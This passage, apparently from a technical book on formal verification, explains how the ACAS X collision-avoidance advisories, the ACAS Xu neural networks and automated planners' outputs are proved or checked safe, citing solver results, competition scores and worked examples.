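n(t) = Vt − (V − v)²/(2k), afterwards

The first part is a parabola and the second a straight line. A pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly, so the aircraft is always on or above the nominal path. Now let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, u the speed at which that distance closes, and h the intruder's height relative to the pilot's starting height. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every time t from now on:

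|r − ut| > 500 or h < n(t) − 100

In words, the intruder must always be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the nominal path. A position above the path does not count as safe, because the pilot is free to climb into it.

This is the implicit form of the region. It is easy to understand but awkward to compute, because it refers to infinitely many times. To remove t, note that the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally only from time (r − 500)/u to time (r + 500)/u. It is enough to compare h with the lowest point of the nominal path during that interval. If the path is already rising when the interval begins, the lowest point is at the beginning, and the whole condition becomes:

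h < n((r − 500)/u) − 100

An aircraft that is descending when the advisory comes will dip before it climbs. Its lowest point may be at the end of the interval or at the bottom of the dip, and each case has its own inequality. Together these inequalities make up the explicit form, which a computer can check with a few additions and multiplications.

For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second. If the pilot responds immediately, the nominal path gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is at least 4,900 feet away. If the pilot responds late, the model allows for acceleration of up to g/3 in the wrong direction during the delay. After a three-second delay, the aircraft could be descending at 32 feet per second and would need another 14 seconds to get 100 feet above its original height. The minimum safe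 distance would then be about 14,100 feet.

The same formulas cover encounters that are not head-on. If the intruder's straight path passes the aircraft at a sideways distance d of more than 500 feet, no NMAC is possible. For a smaller d, the head-on formulas apply with √(500² − d²) in place of 500.

The advisory "clear of conflict" needs separate treatment because it gives the pilot no instruction. The team counted it as safe only if the system could issue a safe advisory one second later, whatever the pilot did in that second.

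### The proof in KeYmaera

The argument so far is geometrical and considers only one advisory at a time. To confirm it for a system that can change its advice, the team used differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix discrete choices with continuous motion. Its formulas often have the form p → [α]q, which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of the program α.

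In the ACAS X formula, p requires the intruder to be in the safe region of the first advisory, and q is the absence of an NMAC. The program α is a loop with three steps:

1. The system keeps its present advisory or switches to any other advisory whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration a.
3. The aircraft move according to the differential equations r′ = −u, h′ = −v and v′ = a. They may do so only while the pilot complies, which means accelerating in the advised direction at the required rate or having already reached the target speed.

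Step 3 can last any length of time and the loop can repeat any number of times, so a run can end at any moment of the encounter. A statement that is true at the end of every run is therefore true throughout the flight.

KeYmaera, a theorem prover for this logic, accepted the proof. The standard way to prove something about a loop is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each pass preserves. Here the invariant is the safe region.

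The team used the implicit form for this proof and then proved in KeYmaera that the explicit form is equivalent. The later paper *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that the team first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit form and found it significantly harder. In theory, an algorithm could have derived one form from the other, but not in a reasonable time, so the researchers built the explicit form by hand.

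The theorem holds for any values of the closing speed, the minimum acceleration and the size of the protected zone, because these are symbols in the formula. It also does not refer to the score table, so when the designers change the table, the proof remains valid and they only have to rerun the comparison.

### Comparing 648 billion grid points

The comparison covers every combination of values for which the table has scores. There are 187 closing speeds, 37 angles, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the previous advisory, which makes 648,591,384,375 points. At each point, a program looks up the table's advisory and tests it against the explicit formula. If the advisory fails, the program looks for another that passes, and if it finds one, the point is a counterexample.

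| Result | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or no advisory provably safe | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Counterexample: a provably safe alternative existed | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% includes situations in which no advisory could pass the test, so it is not a success rate. The 2.3% does not measure how often a flight would receive a bad advisory, because every grid point counts equally, however rare the situation, and the designers placed the points closer together where danger is greater.

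The choice of points also affects the percentage. When Jeannin and colleagues repeated the test for the 2016 paper, they restricted it to about 196 billion points at which the previous message was "clear of conflict". They again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of that smaller set. Another 10 to 13 billion points had no provably safe advisory.

Slower pilots produced slightly fewer counterexamples in the 2015 comparison. This does not show that delay improves safety, because a delay leaves more situations with no safe option, and the definition of a counterexample excludes those.

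The comparison also doesn't cover the states between grid points. Interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a grid cell even if it isn't the best at any corner, so checking the corners doesn't show which advisory is best inside. The 2016 paper therefore calls the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The theorem about safe regions is proved, but the claim that ACAS X follows them rests on checks at a finite number of points.

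### A "do not climb" advisory that causes the danger

One counterexample begins with two aircraft 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate.

If neither pilot changes course, the aircraft are at the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart. They cross horizontally after 22 seconds, and by then the climbing aircraft is more than 1,000 feet above the other.

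The table instead advises "do not climb". The pilot obeys at once and levels off after about six seconds, having gained 155 feet. In the 22 seconds before the aircraft cross, the intruder descends 1,111 feet, to 89 feet above the pilot's starting height. The two aircraft pass within 67 feet of each other vertically, so the advisory causes an NMAC in a crossing that would otherwise have been safe.

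Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and that the ACAS X developers were improving the timing components as a result. The 2016 paper describes a similar case with different speeds and a height difference of 600 feet, and reports that the developers had found that behaviour independently through simulation. Simulation could therefore also find faults of this kind, although the proof-based method searched for them far more systematically.

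The comparison also found cases where the table issues no advisory but perhaps should. In one, the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table outputs "clear of conflict". If the pilot happens to climb during the next second, a "descend" advisory issued immediately afterward comes too late to prevent an NMAC, though the same advisory one second earlier would have prevented it.

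A counterexample of either sort is a potential fault. In the test, the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas the real system can issue a new one every second. In the "do not climb" case, it would have had about 20 seconds to change its advice. Aircraft in the test also keep their vertical speed, but a fast-descending aircraft may be more likely to level off than to continue descending. When the team tested counterexamples in the full system, ACAS X resolved many, but not all, of them with later advisories.

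### Allowing the system to correct itself

The ACAS X designers had objected to the first analysis on this point. Their system is designed to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often starts with mild advice such as "do not descend" and strengthens it only if the danger grows. A test that requires the first advisory to keep the aircraft safe permanently will reject this approach even when it works.

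The 2016 paper therefore introduced the "safeable" advisory, one that is already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. To find the safeable region, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach by the time the pilot responds to a second advisory. They then applied the strongest available climb from the lowest position and the strongest available descent from the highest. An intruder is in the region if at least one of these two plans avoids it. The team proved this result in KeYmaera X, the prover's successor, and compared it with all 648 billion grid points. The computation took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

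The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Even 899 million is less than 0.14% of the points. Most of the original counterexamples thus came from the assumption that the first advisory would never change.

The remaining cases are more serious because they may be points of no return. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher, descending faster and 1,500 feet away. The table tells the pilot to maintain the descent. The pilot begins to comply after five seconds and can respond to a second advisory after seven. By then, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent avoids an NMAC, but "do not descend" as the first advisory would have left a way to avoid it.

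Some of these cases may still be false alarms, because the safeable test fixes one plan at the outset, while ACAS X can base its next advisory on the pilot's response. The team gave the cases to the designers as short, difficult scenarios for testing the full system.

### Intruders that manoeuvre

The follow-up analysis still requires the intruder to fly in a straight line, and both Jeannin papers list curved paths as future work. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes part of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently.

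In each round of the game, the system issues an advisory, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder then chooses its own. Some models also let the intruder vary the closing speed within limits, which corresponds to a turn. The game treats the intruder as hostile because, although a real one would not try to cause a collision, it might move in the wrong direction out of confusion, and a strategy that beats a hostile opponent also works against a confused one.

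Cleaveland and colleagues had to limit the intruder's acceleration. If it could always outmanoeuvre the other aircraft, no strategy would guarantee an escape.

Their theorems for the game guarantee that the pilot always has at least one manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC, whereas the 2015 result guarantees that every response complying with the advisory is safe. The game covers far more realistic encounters, but it places more responsibility on the pilot, who has to choose a response that avoids an NMAC and not simply one that complies.

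### Probabilities over runs

None of these proofs shows how likely a dangerous encounter is. To address this, the 2014 study used PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which can express the probability that a temporal formula holds. In PCTL, F means "eventually", G means "always" and X means "in the next state". The query P=?[F NMAC] returns the probability that a run eventually reaches an NMAC, and P>0.1[F NMAC] is true in any state from which that probability exceeds 10%.

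Once the table has fixed the advisory in every state, the model checker computes these probabilities backwards from zero seconds, much as the optimiser computed the scores. When one formula contains another, the checker first marks the states where the inner formula is true, then treats that mark as an ordinary fact.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou checked three kinds of event. In their formulas, COC stands for "clear of conflict", and adv = ps means the pilot is following the advisory.

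| Event | Formula | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision | P=?[F NMAC] | At most 6.92 in 10,000 from any starting state |
| Near-collision although the pilot always reacts at once | P=?[F NMAC given G (adv = ps)] | At most 2.30 in 100 million |
| No advisory despite a likely near-collision | P=?[F (P=1[X COC] ∧ P>0.1[F NMAC])] | At most 0.3% |
| Split advisory: an alert stops and another begins | P=?[F (¬COC ∧ P=1[X COC] ∧ P>0[F ¬COC])] | Example runs, mostly after the pilot failed to follow an advisory |

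The first two results differ by a factor of about 30,000. In this model, almost every near mid-air collision happens because the pilot reacts late or not at all, so a better table could prevent only a few of them.

The checker can also print the most likely run that ends in an NMAC even with a perfect pilot. In one such run, the pilot is climbing steeply from 1,000 feet below the intruder and is on course to pass well above it, so the system gives no advice. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too. Seven seconds later the system advises a descent, and then a stronger one. The intruder's climb weakens just as the pilot starts down, and the aircraft end up 100 feet apart. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found it encouraging that the intruder has to change its behaviour twice, at exactly the wrong moments, to produce this result.

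The third row concerns the silent states close to a collision. From some positions where the aircraft are level and less than 100 feet apart in height, the problem is certain to occur in the last 12 seconds or so. The low figure of 0.3% means an encounter starting 40 seconds out is unlikely to reach such a position.

As printed, the formula for split advisories is weaker than its description. "Eventually" normally includes the present moment, so the alert already in progress satisfies the last condition, and the formula would count any alert that ends as a split advisory. The example run does show a split advisory of the intended kind, even with a pilot who obeys at once. The system advises a climb for two seconds, cancels it when the intruder stops descending, and advises a descent one second later. A possible cause is that switching an alert off and on again carries a lower penalty in the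 optimisation than reversing it directly.

### How far to trust the probabilities

These numbers depend on the checker's grid. Averaged over a typical set of starting states, the probability of an NMAC under the original table was 4.85 in 10,000 on a fairly coarse grid and 2.90 in 10,000 on a much finer one. Nearly 39 million simulated encounters, which needed no grid for the aircraft's motion, gave a probability of about 2.5 in 10,000. The coarse grid overestimated the probability by a factor of almost two. An error of that size matters when engineers compare two similar tables, but it is small compared with the effect of the pilot's reaction time.

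A finer grid can make the table less safe if the costs stay the same. When the researchers recomputed the table on finer grids with the original costs, the new policies alerted pilots less often and had more near mid-air collisions (NMACs). The extra detail let the optimiser improve the total score, most easily by reducing alerts. The researchers then searched for new costs and obtained tables that cut the NMAC probability by roughly 15% on the finer grids.

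Jeannin and colleagues criticise this approach because it analyses a model built on the one that produced the table, and so shares that model's assumptions. If real pilots respond less often than the model predicts, the optimiser and the checker will both be wrong in the same direction. Each new version also needs a new analysis. The safe regions come from a separate model of how aircraft move, but they don't show how often anything happens.

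Neither study includes sensor errors. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* simulated encounters with random measurement errors and varied pilot responses. The usual estimates of NMAC probability were often too low. Pilot performance also had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X, which agrees with the 2014 result despite the different method.

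### From the studies to the cockpit

ACAS X is now a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xr for helicopters and ACAS Xu for drones. Researchers have also replaced the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks. According to Stroeve, the industry standard for ACAS Xa contains 362 algorithms, and RTCA, which distributes its data files, supplies 80 megabytes of tables. The standard leaves out the decision model and the costs behind those tables. An outside team could therefore compare the tables with Jeannin's safe regions, but it would have to reconstruct the model before repeating the designers' optimisation.

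Regulators have moved faster than airlines. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, written about a year after an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac in January 2025, reports that US and European authorities had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. A US bill pressing the FAA to plan for its widespread adoption had not yet become law. Stroeve says commercial aircraft currently use TCAS II version 7.1, and in October 2026 Morast (2026), in *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, still described how pilots could get more warning by combining TCAS with position broadcasts from other aircraft.

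In a simulation of the Potomac collision that the FAA presented to investigators, a prototype of ACAS Xr would have alerted the helicopter's crew to the airliner 73 seconds before impact. But neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have told the airliner's pilots to climb or descend, because both systems suppress such advice near the ground. ACAS Xa handles low-altitude limits like this through its online scores, which Jeannin's team excluded from its table comparison because they would have made it several orders of magnitude larger.

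## Solver checks on neural-network decisions

ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, began as a table of scores like the one for airliners. Instead of climbs, it advises weak or strong turns to the left or right, or "clear of conflict" if no turn is needed. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

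Jeannin's team could compare the airliner table with the safe regions one grid point at a time. A network has no grid points because it computes a score for every possible distance, angle and speed. But it is a fixed formula, so a solver can check a whole range of inputs at once.

### From a network to constraints

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative.

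The weighted sums are linear, so a solver can use them as they are. Each ReLU with input z and output f adds a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and f = z) or (z ≤ 0 and f = 0)

To check a property, an engineer also gives the solver the permitted range of inputs and the negation of the property. The solver then searches for a counterexample, as it did for the overtaking car's gap rule.

For example, suppose a vehicle at a junction measures a quantity x and goes whenever y is above 0, where

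y = relu(x − 0.2) − relu(2x − 0.8) − 0.1

The vehicle must never go when x is between 0 and 0.5. Tests at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give y = −0.1, −0.05 and 0, so all three pass. A solver instead considers the four combinations of active and inactive units:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | Formula for y | Where the vehicle wrongly goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 | Nowhere |
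| Active | Inactive | 0.2 to 0.4 | x − 0.3 | x above 0.3 |
| Active | Active | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 − x | x below 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

The solver can return x = 0.4, where y = 0.1. The vehicle wrongly goes at every x between 0.3 and 0.5, but y falls back to exactly 0 at the last test point.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, the same class of difficulty as SAT solving. A practical tool has to avoid examining most of the combinations.

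### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that may break some constraints and corrects the values step by step. Reluplex treats ReLUs the same way, temporarily allowing a unit's input and output to be inconsistent and then correcting one of them. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times.

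The solver also calculates upper and lower bounds as it runs. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive, the unit must be active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active.

They first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none, two other SMT solvers answered two each, and the optimiser Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

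The prototype has one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and gives a score to each of the five advisories. The lowest score wins. The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
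| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties, for different situations) | 42 for each | All proved |
| The advice is consistent within a given region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | All proved |
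| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time in five. The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was faulty. It did not account for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A network that has just advised a turn may therefore continue to do so even when the intruder is far away.

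The last violation was a real fault, in which the network's advice disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so the solver's main contribution was the 130 proofs, which no number of simulations could have provided. The proofs may not be fully reliable, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic and Katz and colleagues do not claim that it is strictly sound.

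The team also tested local robustness, which requires that the advisory stay the same when each input changes by at most δ. At one of five test points, Reluplex found that the advisory could change within δ = 0.05 but proved that it could not change within δ = 0.025. Local robustness can be specified without knowing what the inputs mean, and it later became the usual property to check in image networks.

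### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Reluplex's successor, Marabou, handles other functions made of straight-line pieces and can divide a search among several processors. The most successful verifiers now rely less on solving constraints and more on calculating bounds.

Suppose engineers repair the junction example by changing the final constant from 0.1 to 0.21. The highest value of y is now −0.01, at x = 0.4, so the vehicle never goes. A verifier has to prove this without calculating y for every x.

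The simplest method passes intervals through the network. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.3 and the second between 0 and 0.2. Therefore y is at most 0.3 − 0 − 0.21 = 0.09, which doesn't rule out a positive y. The bound is too high because it combines the first unit's output at x = 0.5 with an output of 0 from the second unit, which occurs only up to x = 0.4.

Linear bound propagation gives a tighter result by keeping x in the formula. Over this range, relu(x − 0.2) is at most 0.6x, while relu(2x − 0.8) is at least α(2x − 0.8) for any α between 0 and 1. This gives:

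y ≤ 0.6x − α(2x − 0.8) − 0.21

The verifier can choose the α that gives the lowest bound. With α = 0.3, the terms in x cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.03. This bound is closer to the true maximum but still above 0.

Branch and bound then divides the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. Below x = 0.4, the second unit is inactive and the first outputs at most 0.2, so y is at most −0.01. Above x = 0.4, both units are active and y = 0.39 − x, which is also at most −0.01. These bounds prove both parts. If either had remained undecided, the verifier would have divided it again.

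This method runs well on graphics processors, which can calculate bounds for many parts at once. It also works with activation functions other than ReLU, as long as straight lines can bound them from above and below.

### The 2025 verification competition

Developers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the 2025 edition, which had 16 regular sets of problems and nine extended ones. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for an unanswered question, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set received 100.

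The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 in the regular track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which combines bound calculations with the conflict learning of SAT solvers, came second with 1,430.2, so ideas from SMT search are still competitive.

The organisers counted 62 answers as wrong or unsupported, although the number depends on how they treat rounding errors. Of these, 55 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and can report that a property holds without proving it. α,β-CROWN had none. But the organisers don't know the correct answer to most problems in advance, so they can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

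The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable weights and constants) to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG-16. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because in some VGG-16 problems only one pixel changes, which can leave most units fixed as active or inactive, while in others all 150,528 input values change. VGG-16 was in the extended track, so its problems did not count towards the scores above.

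ACAS Xu is still one of the standard problem sets, with 186 cases and a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of about 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first property. Commercial software can now run the check, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* gives instructions. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

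### From one decision to a whole encounter

These results concern one advisory at a time, and a sequence of acceptable advisories can still end in a collision. For example, one property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy this property each time, while the aircraft flew almost straight into the intruder. The real networks tend to repeat an advisory, which makes such behaviour less likely but does not rule it out.

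Closed-loop analysis therefore combines the network with the motion of the aircraft. A typical method has four steps:

1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds for both aircraft.
2. Convert these into the network's inputs, calculate bounds on the five scores, and list every advisory that could have the lowest.
3. For each such advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. In the simplest model, an aircraft at (x, y) with speed v and heading ω follows x′ = v cos ω, y′ = v sin ω and ω′ = u, where the advisory sets the turn rate u to 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second in the advised direction.
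4. Check the new sets for collisions. If there are none, return to step 2 with the network that matches the latest advisory.

Each pass makes the sets slightly too large, and the errors accumulate, so false alarms become more likely the longer the encounter lasts.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved two simplified systems safe by following such sets, one system giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the ACAS Xu prototype itself was unsafe. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder flying straight, they found collisions that also occurred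 without the rounding.

In one of their traces, the system gave strong advice late. With 16 seconds until the aircraft lost vertical separation, the intruder was 4,208 feet away and the system was advising a weak right turn. It advised a strong right turn only with seven seconds left, at 2,306 feet, just as it switched from one of its networks to another. Two seconds later the distance was 1,787 feet and shrinking by about 274 feet per second. At that rate it would be about 420 feet when vertical separation was lost, which is inside the 500-foot limit.

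Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, measured how easily random simulation finds collisions. In their broadest test, the aircraft started at least 60,760 feet apart at the same altitude, with random speeds and intruder headings. The collision rate was 0.0008%, or eight collisions in a million runs. The table's column heading gives the figure as a percentage, but its caption gives it as collisions per million runs, which would mean less than one collision in the whole test. When the intruder turned continuously, the rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%. These are not accident rates for real flights, because the researchers drew all speeds and headings with equal probability. They considered a full proof for this range of starting states beyond the tools of the time.

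Another approach verifies safety over a whole encounter by checking individual decisions. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied a simplified game in which a hostile intruder has weaker vertical acceleration than the aircraft it pursues. They called a state critical if the aircraft can still escape, but only by choosing the right action now. If the network chooses a safe action in every critical state, the aircraft never enters a state from which escape is uncertain, so it cannot collide with the intruder.

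The team divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical, and used Z3 to check a network with two layers of 16 units. Z3 proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, or about 12%, and found a counterexample in over 90% of the rest. Some of these counterexamples may be false alarms, because the team enlarged the critical region to simplify the check. In a random sample, only 9.9% of encounters entered a critical cube, so ordinary simulation would seldom have tested the network's decisions there.

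### Closed-loop tools in 2026

A separate annual competition covers closed-loop problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 sets of problems, including one based on the vertical version of the collision-avoidance networks. In that set, an intruder starts about 130 feet below a descending aircraft, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds.

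If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove the property for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration, they prove it only for the slowest descent. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation is not yet a near mid-air collision. The tools fix the pilot's strategy in advance, so a proof does not cover a pilot who switches between accelerations.

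The competition's networks have at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. One problem, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, remained unsolved for another year. The manoeuvre looked stable in simulations by the tool CORA, but the sets of states CORA calculated grew too large to prove anything. Training a network on sets of states instead of single points can help with this. CORA verified a navigation network trained this way in about two seconds, compared with 412 seconds for one trained ordinarily.

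*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions another approach, in which researchers train a second network to imitate the vehicle's motion and verify the two networks as a single network. The result depends on how closely the second network matches the vehicle's actual motion.

### Properties of camera images

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because each input is a physical quantity. "The intruder is near and to the left" becomes a range of distances and angles. A network that reads camera images may have thousands of inputs, and nobody has a formula for which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A property such as "brake if there is a pedestrian ahead" therefore cannot go directly into a solver.

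Most image problems at VNN-COMP use local robustness instead. A person chooses an image with a known label, and the verifier checks whether the label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. This can expose fragile decisions, but it covers only images very close to the chosen ones. Small independent changes to pixels also look little like the effects of rain or a new viewpoint. One set of problems models real camera movement, but only over distances of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

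The best available way to specify requirements for a network that takes images as input is to add a generative network that produces those images from a few meaningful quantities. Kaulen and colleagues describe a problem of this kind for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces an image for the steering network. The verifier treats both networks as one, with four inputs instead of thousands, so an engineer can require the aircraft to steer left whenever it is too far to the right. The combined network can also be used in a closed-loop analysis, because the aircraft's motion determines its next position and heading.

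This answers the objection that such properties cannot be stated, but it makes the proof depend on the generator. If the generator never produces fog or a worn centre line, the proof does not cover them. Engineers would need separate evidence from data, which no solver can supply, that real camera images resemble those the generator can produce. The result is still more useful than local robustness, because it concerns where the vehicle goes and covers a continuous range of positions.

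### Large models

The method is far from covering the largest networks in use. The vision transformers at VNN-COMP 2025 share their basic architecture with large language models, but they had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The α,β-CROWN team had made the transformers shallow and narrow, and replaced one of their standard components, to make verification feasible. The transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. VNN-COMP's organisers cite robot controllers that combine vision, language and action as a reason for their work, but none of the 25 problem sets includes such a controller.

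One set, safeNLP, does involve language, in the form of questions put to chatbots. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The verifier checks only the small network, not the language model. It takes several rewordings of a sentence, finds the smallest box that contains their lists of numbers, and tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover new rewordings that fall outside the box.

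Some developers accept a weaker guarantee so that they can check larger networks. NNV, another tool in the competition, can apply a statistical method to these networks, but its conclusions then hold only with a stated probability. When a large model controls a vehicle, a solver can currently check a small component around the model, such as an input filter, but not the model's own decisions.

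## Checking a plan and a planner's claims

A solver that verifies a neural network has to do all the reasoning, because the network doesn't record why its output is right. A planner searches a formal planning task one action at a time, so it can record the reasons for its answer as it works. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no plan.

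Another option is to prove the planner itself correct. Nicodemus (2026), in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*, argues that this works badly because the best planners are complicated, a verified version runs more slowly, and every change to the code requires a change to the proof. A certificate for each answer avoids these problems. The planner may still contain bugs, but the operator knows that the certified answer is right.

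### Executing the plan

To support the claim that a plan works, a planner needs to supply nothing extra, because the plan is the proof, as Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*, put it. A plan validator executes it on the planning task:

1. It starts in the initial state with a total cost of 0.
2. It takes the actions in order. If every precondition of the next action holds, the validator applies the action's effects and adds its cost to the total. If a precondition fails, it stops and reports the failed step.
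3. After the last action, it tests whether the state contains every goal fact. If it does, the validator accepts the plan and reports its cost.

Suppose a planner sends the rover to Crater and back along the ridge with three battery units. A move that uses the last unit must end at Base, so a move to anywhere else requires at least two units.

| Step | Action | Precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
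| 1 | Move from Base to Ridge | At Base, 2 units or more | Ridge, 2 units, no sample |
| 2 | Move from Ridge to Crater | At Ridge, 2 units or more | Crater, 1 unit, no sample |
| 3 | Sample | At Crater | Crater, 1 unit, sample aboard |
| 4 | Move from Crater to Ridge | At Crater, 2 units or more | Rejected: the move would leave 0 units on Ridge |

The validator checks only the states along the plan, so its work grows with the plan's length, not with the number of possible states. Validation is usually very fast, but some tasks need extremely long plans. For example, moving 30 discs in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes more than a billion steps.

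Planning researchers routinely run validators. Nicodemus lists VAL (written in C++), INVAL (written in Lisp), and a validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote and proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. All three read tasks in PDDL, the standard input language for planners.

### Time and continuous change

The algorithm above treats actions as instantaneous and runs them one after another. A real rover may drive while its radio transmits, and its battery drains gradually as it drives. PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with time and numbers, can describe this. Howey and Long built VAL to check plans written in it.

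In a timed plan, each action has a start time and a duration. Its conditions may apply at the start, at the end or throughout, and its effects may occur at either end. VAL arranges all starts and ends on one timeline and applies the effects in order. Between consecutive events, it checks every condition that must hold throughout an action. It also rejects plans in which two actions interfere at the same moment, for example if one removes a fact that the other needs.

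Continuous change makes the conditions between events harder to check. Imagine a solar-powered rover that starts a four-hour drive with 1.5 units of charge. Driving uses 2 units an hour. The sun is rising, so after t hours the panels supply power at a rate of t units an hour. The charge is then:

b(t) = 1.5 − 2t + t²/2

The rover starts and finishes the drive with 1.5 units, but b(t) reaches 0 after one hour and is negative until the third. A validator that tested only the two ends would accept the drive. VAL works out the formula for the changing quantity and looks for when it crosses the limit, so it can reject this plan. It finds those times numerically, which leaves some doubt when a quantity only just touches its limit.

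### Proving that no plan exists

Rejecting the ridge plan doesn't show that the rover's mission is impossible, because another plan might work. In larger tasks, we can't try every plan, because a rover can drive back and forth indefinitely, which makes the number of plans infinite. A proof of unsolvability needs a statement about all reachable states.

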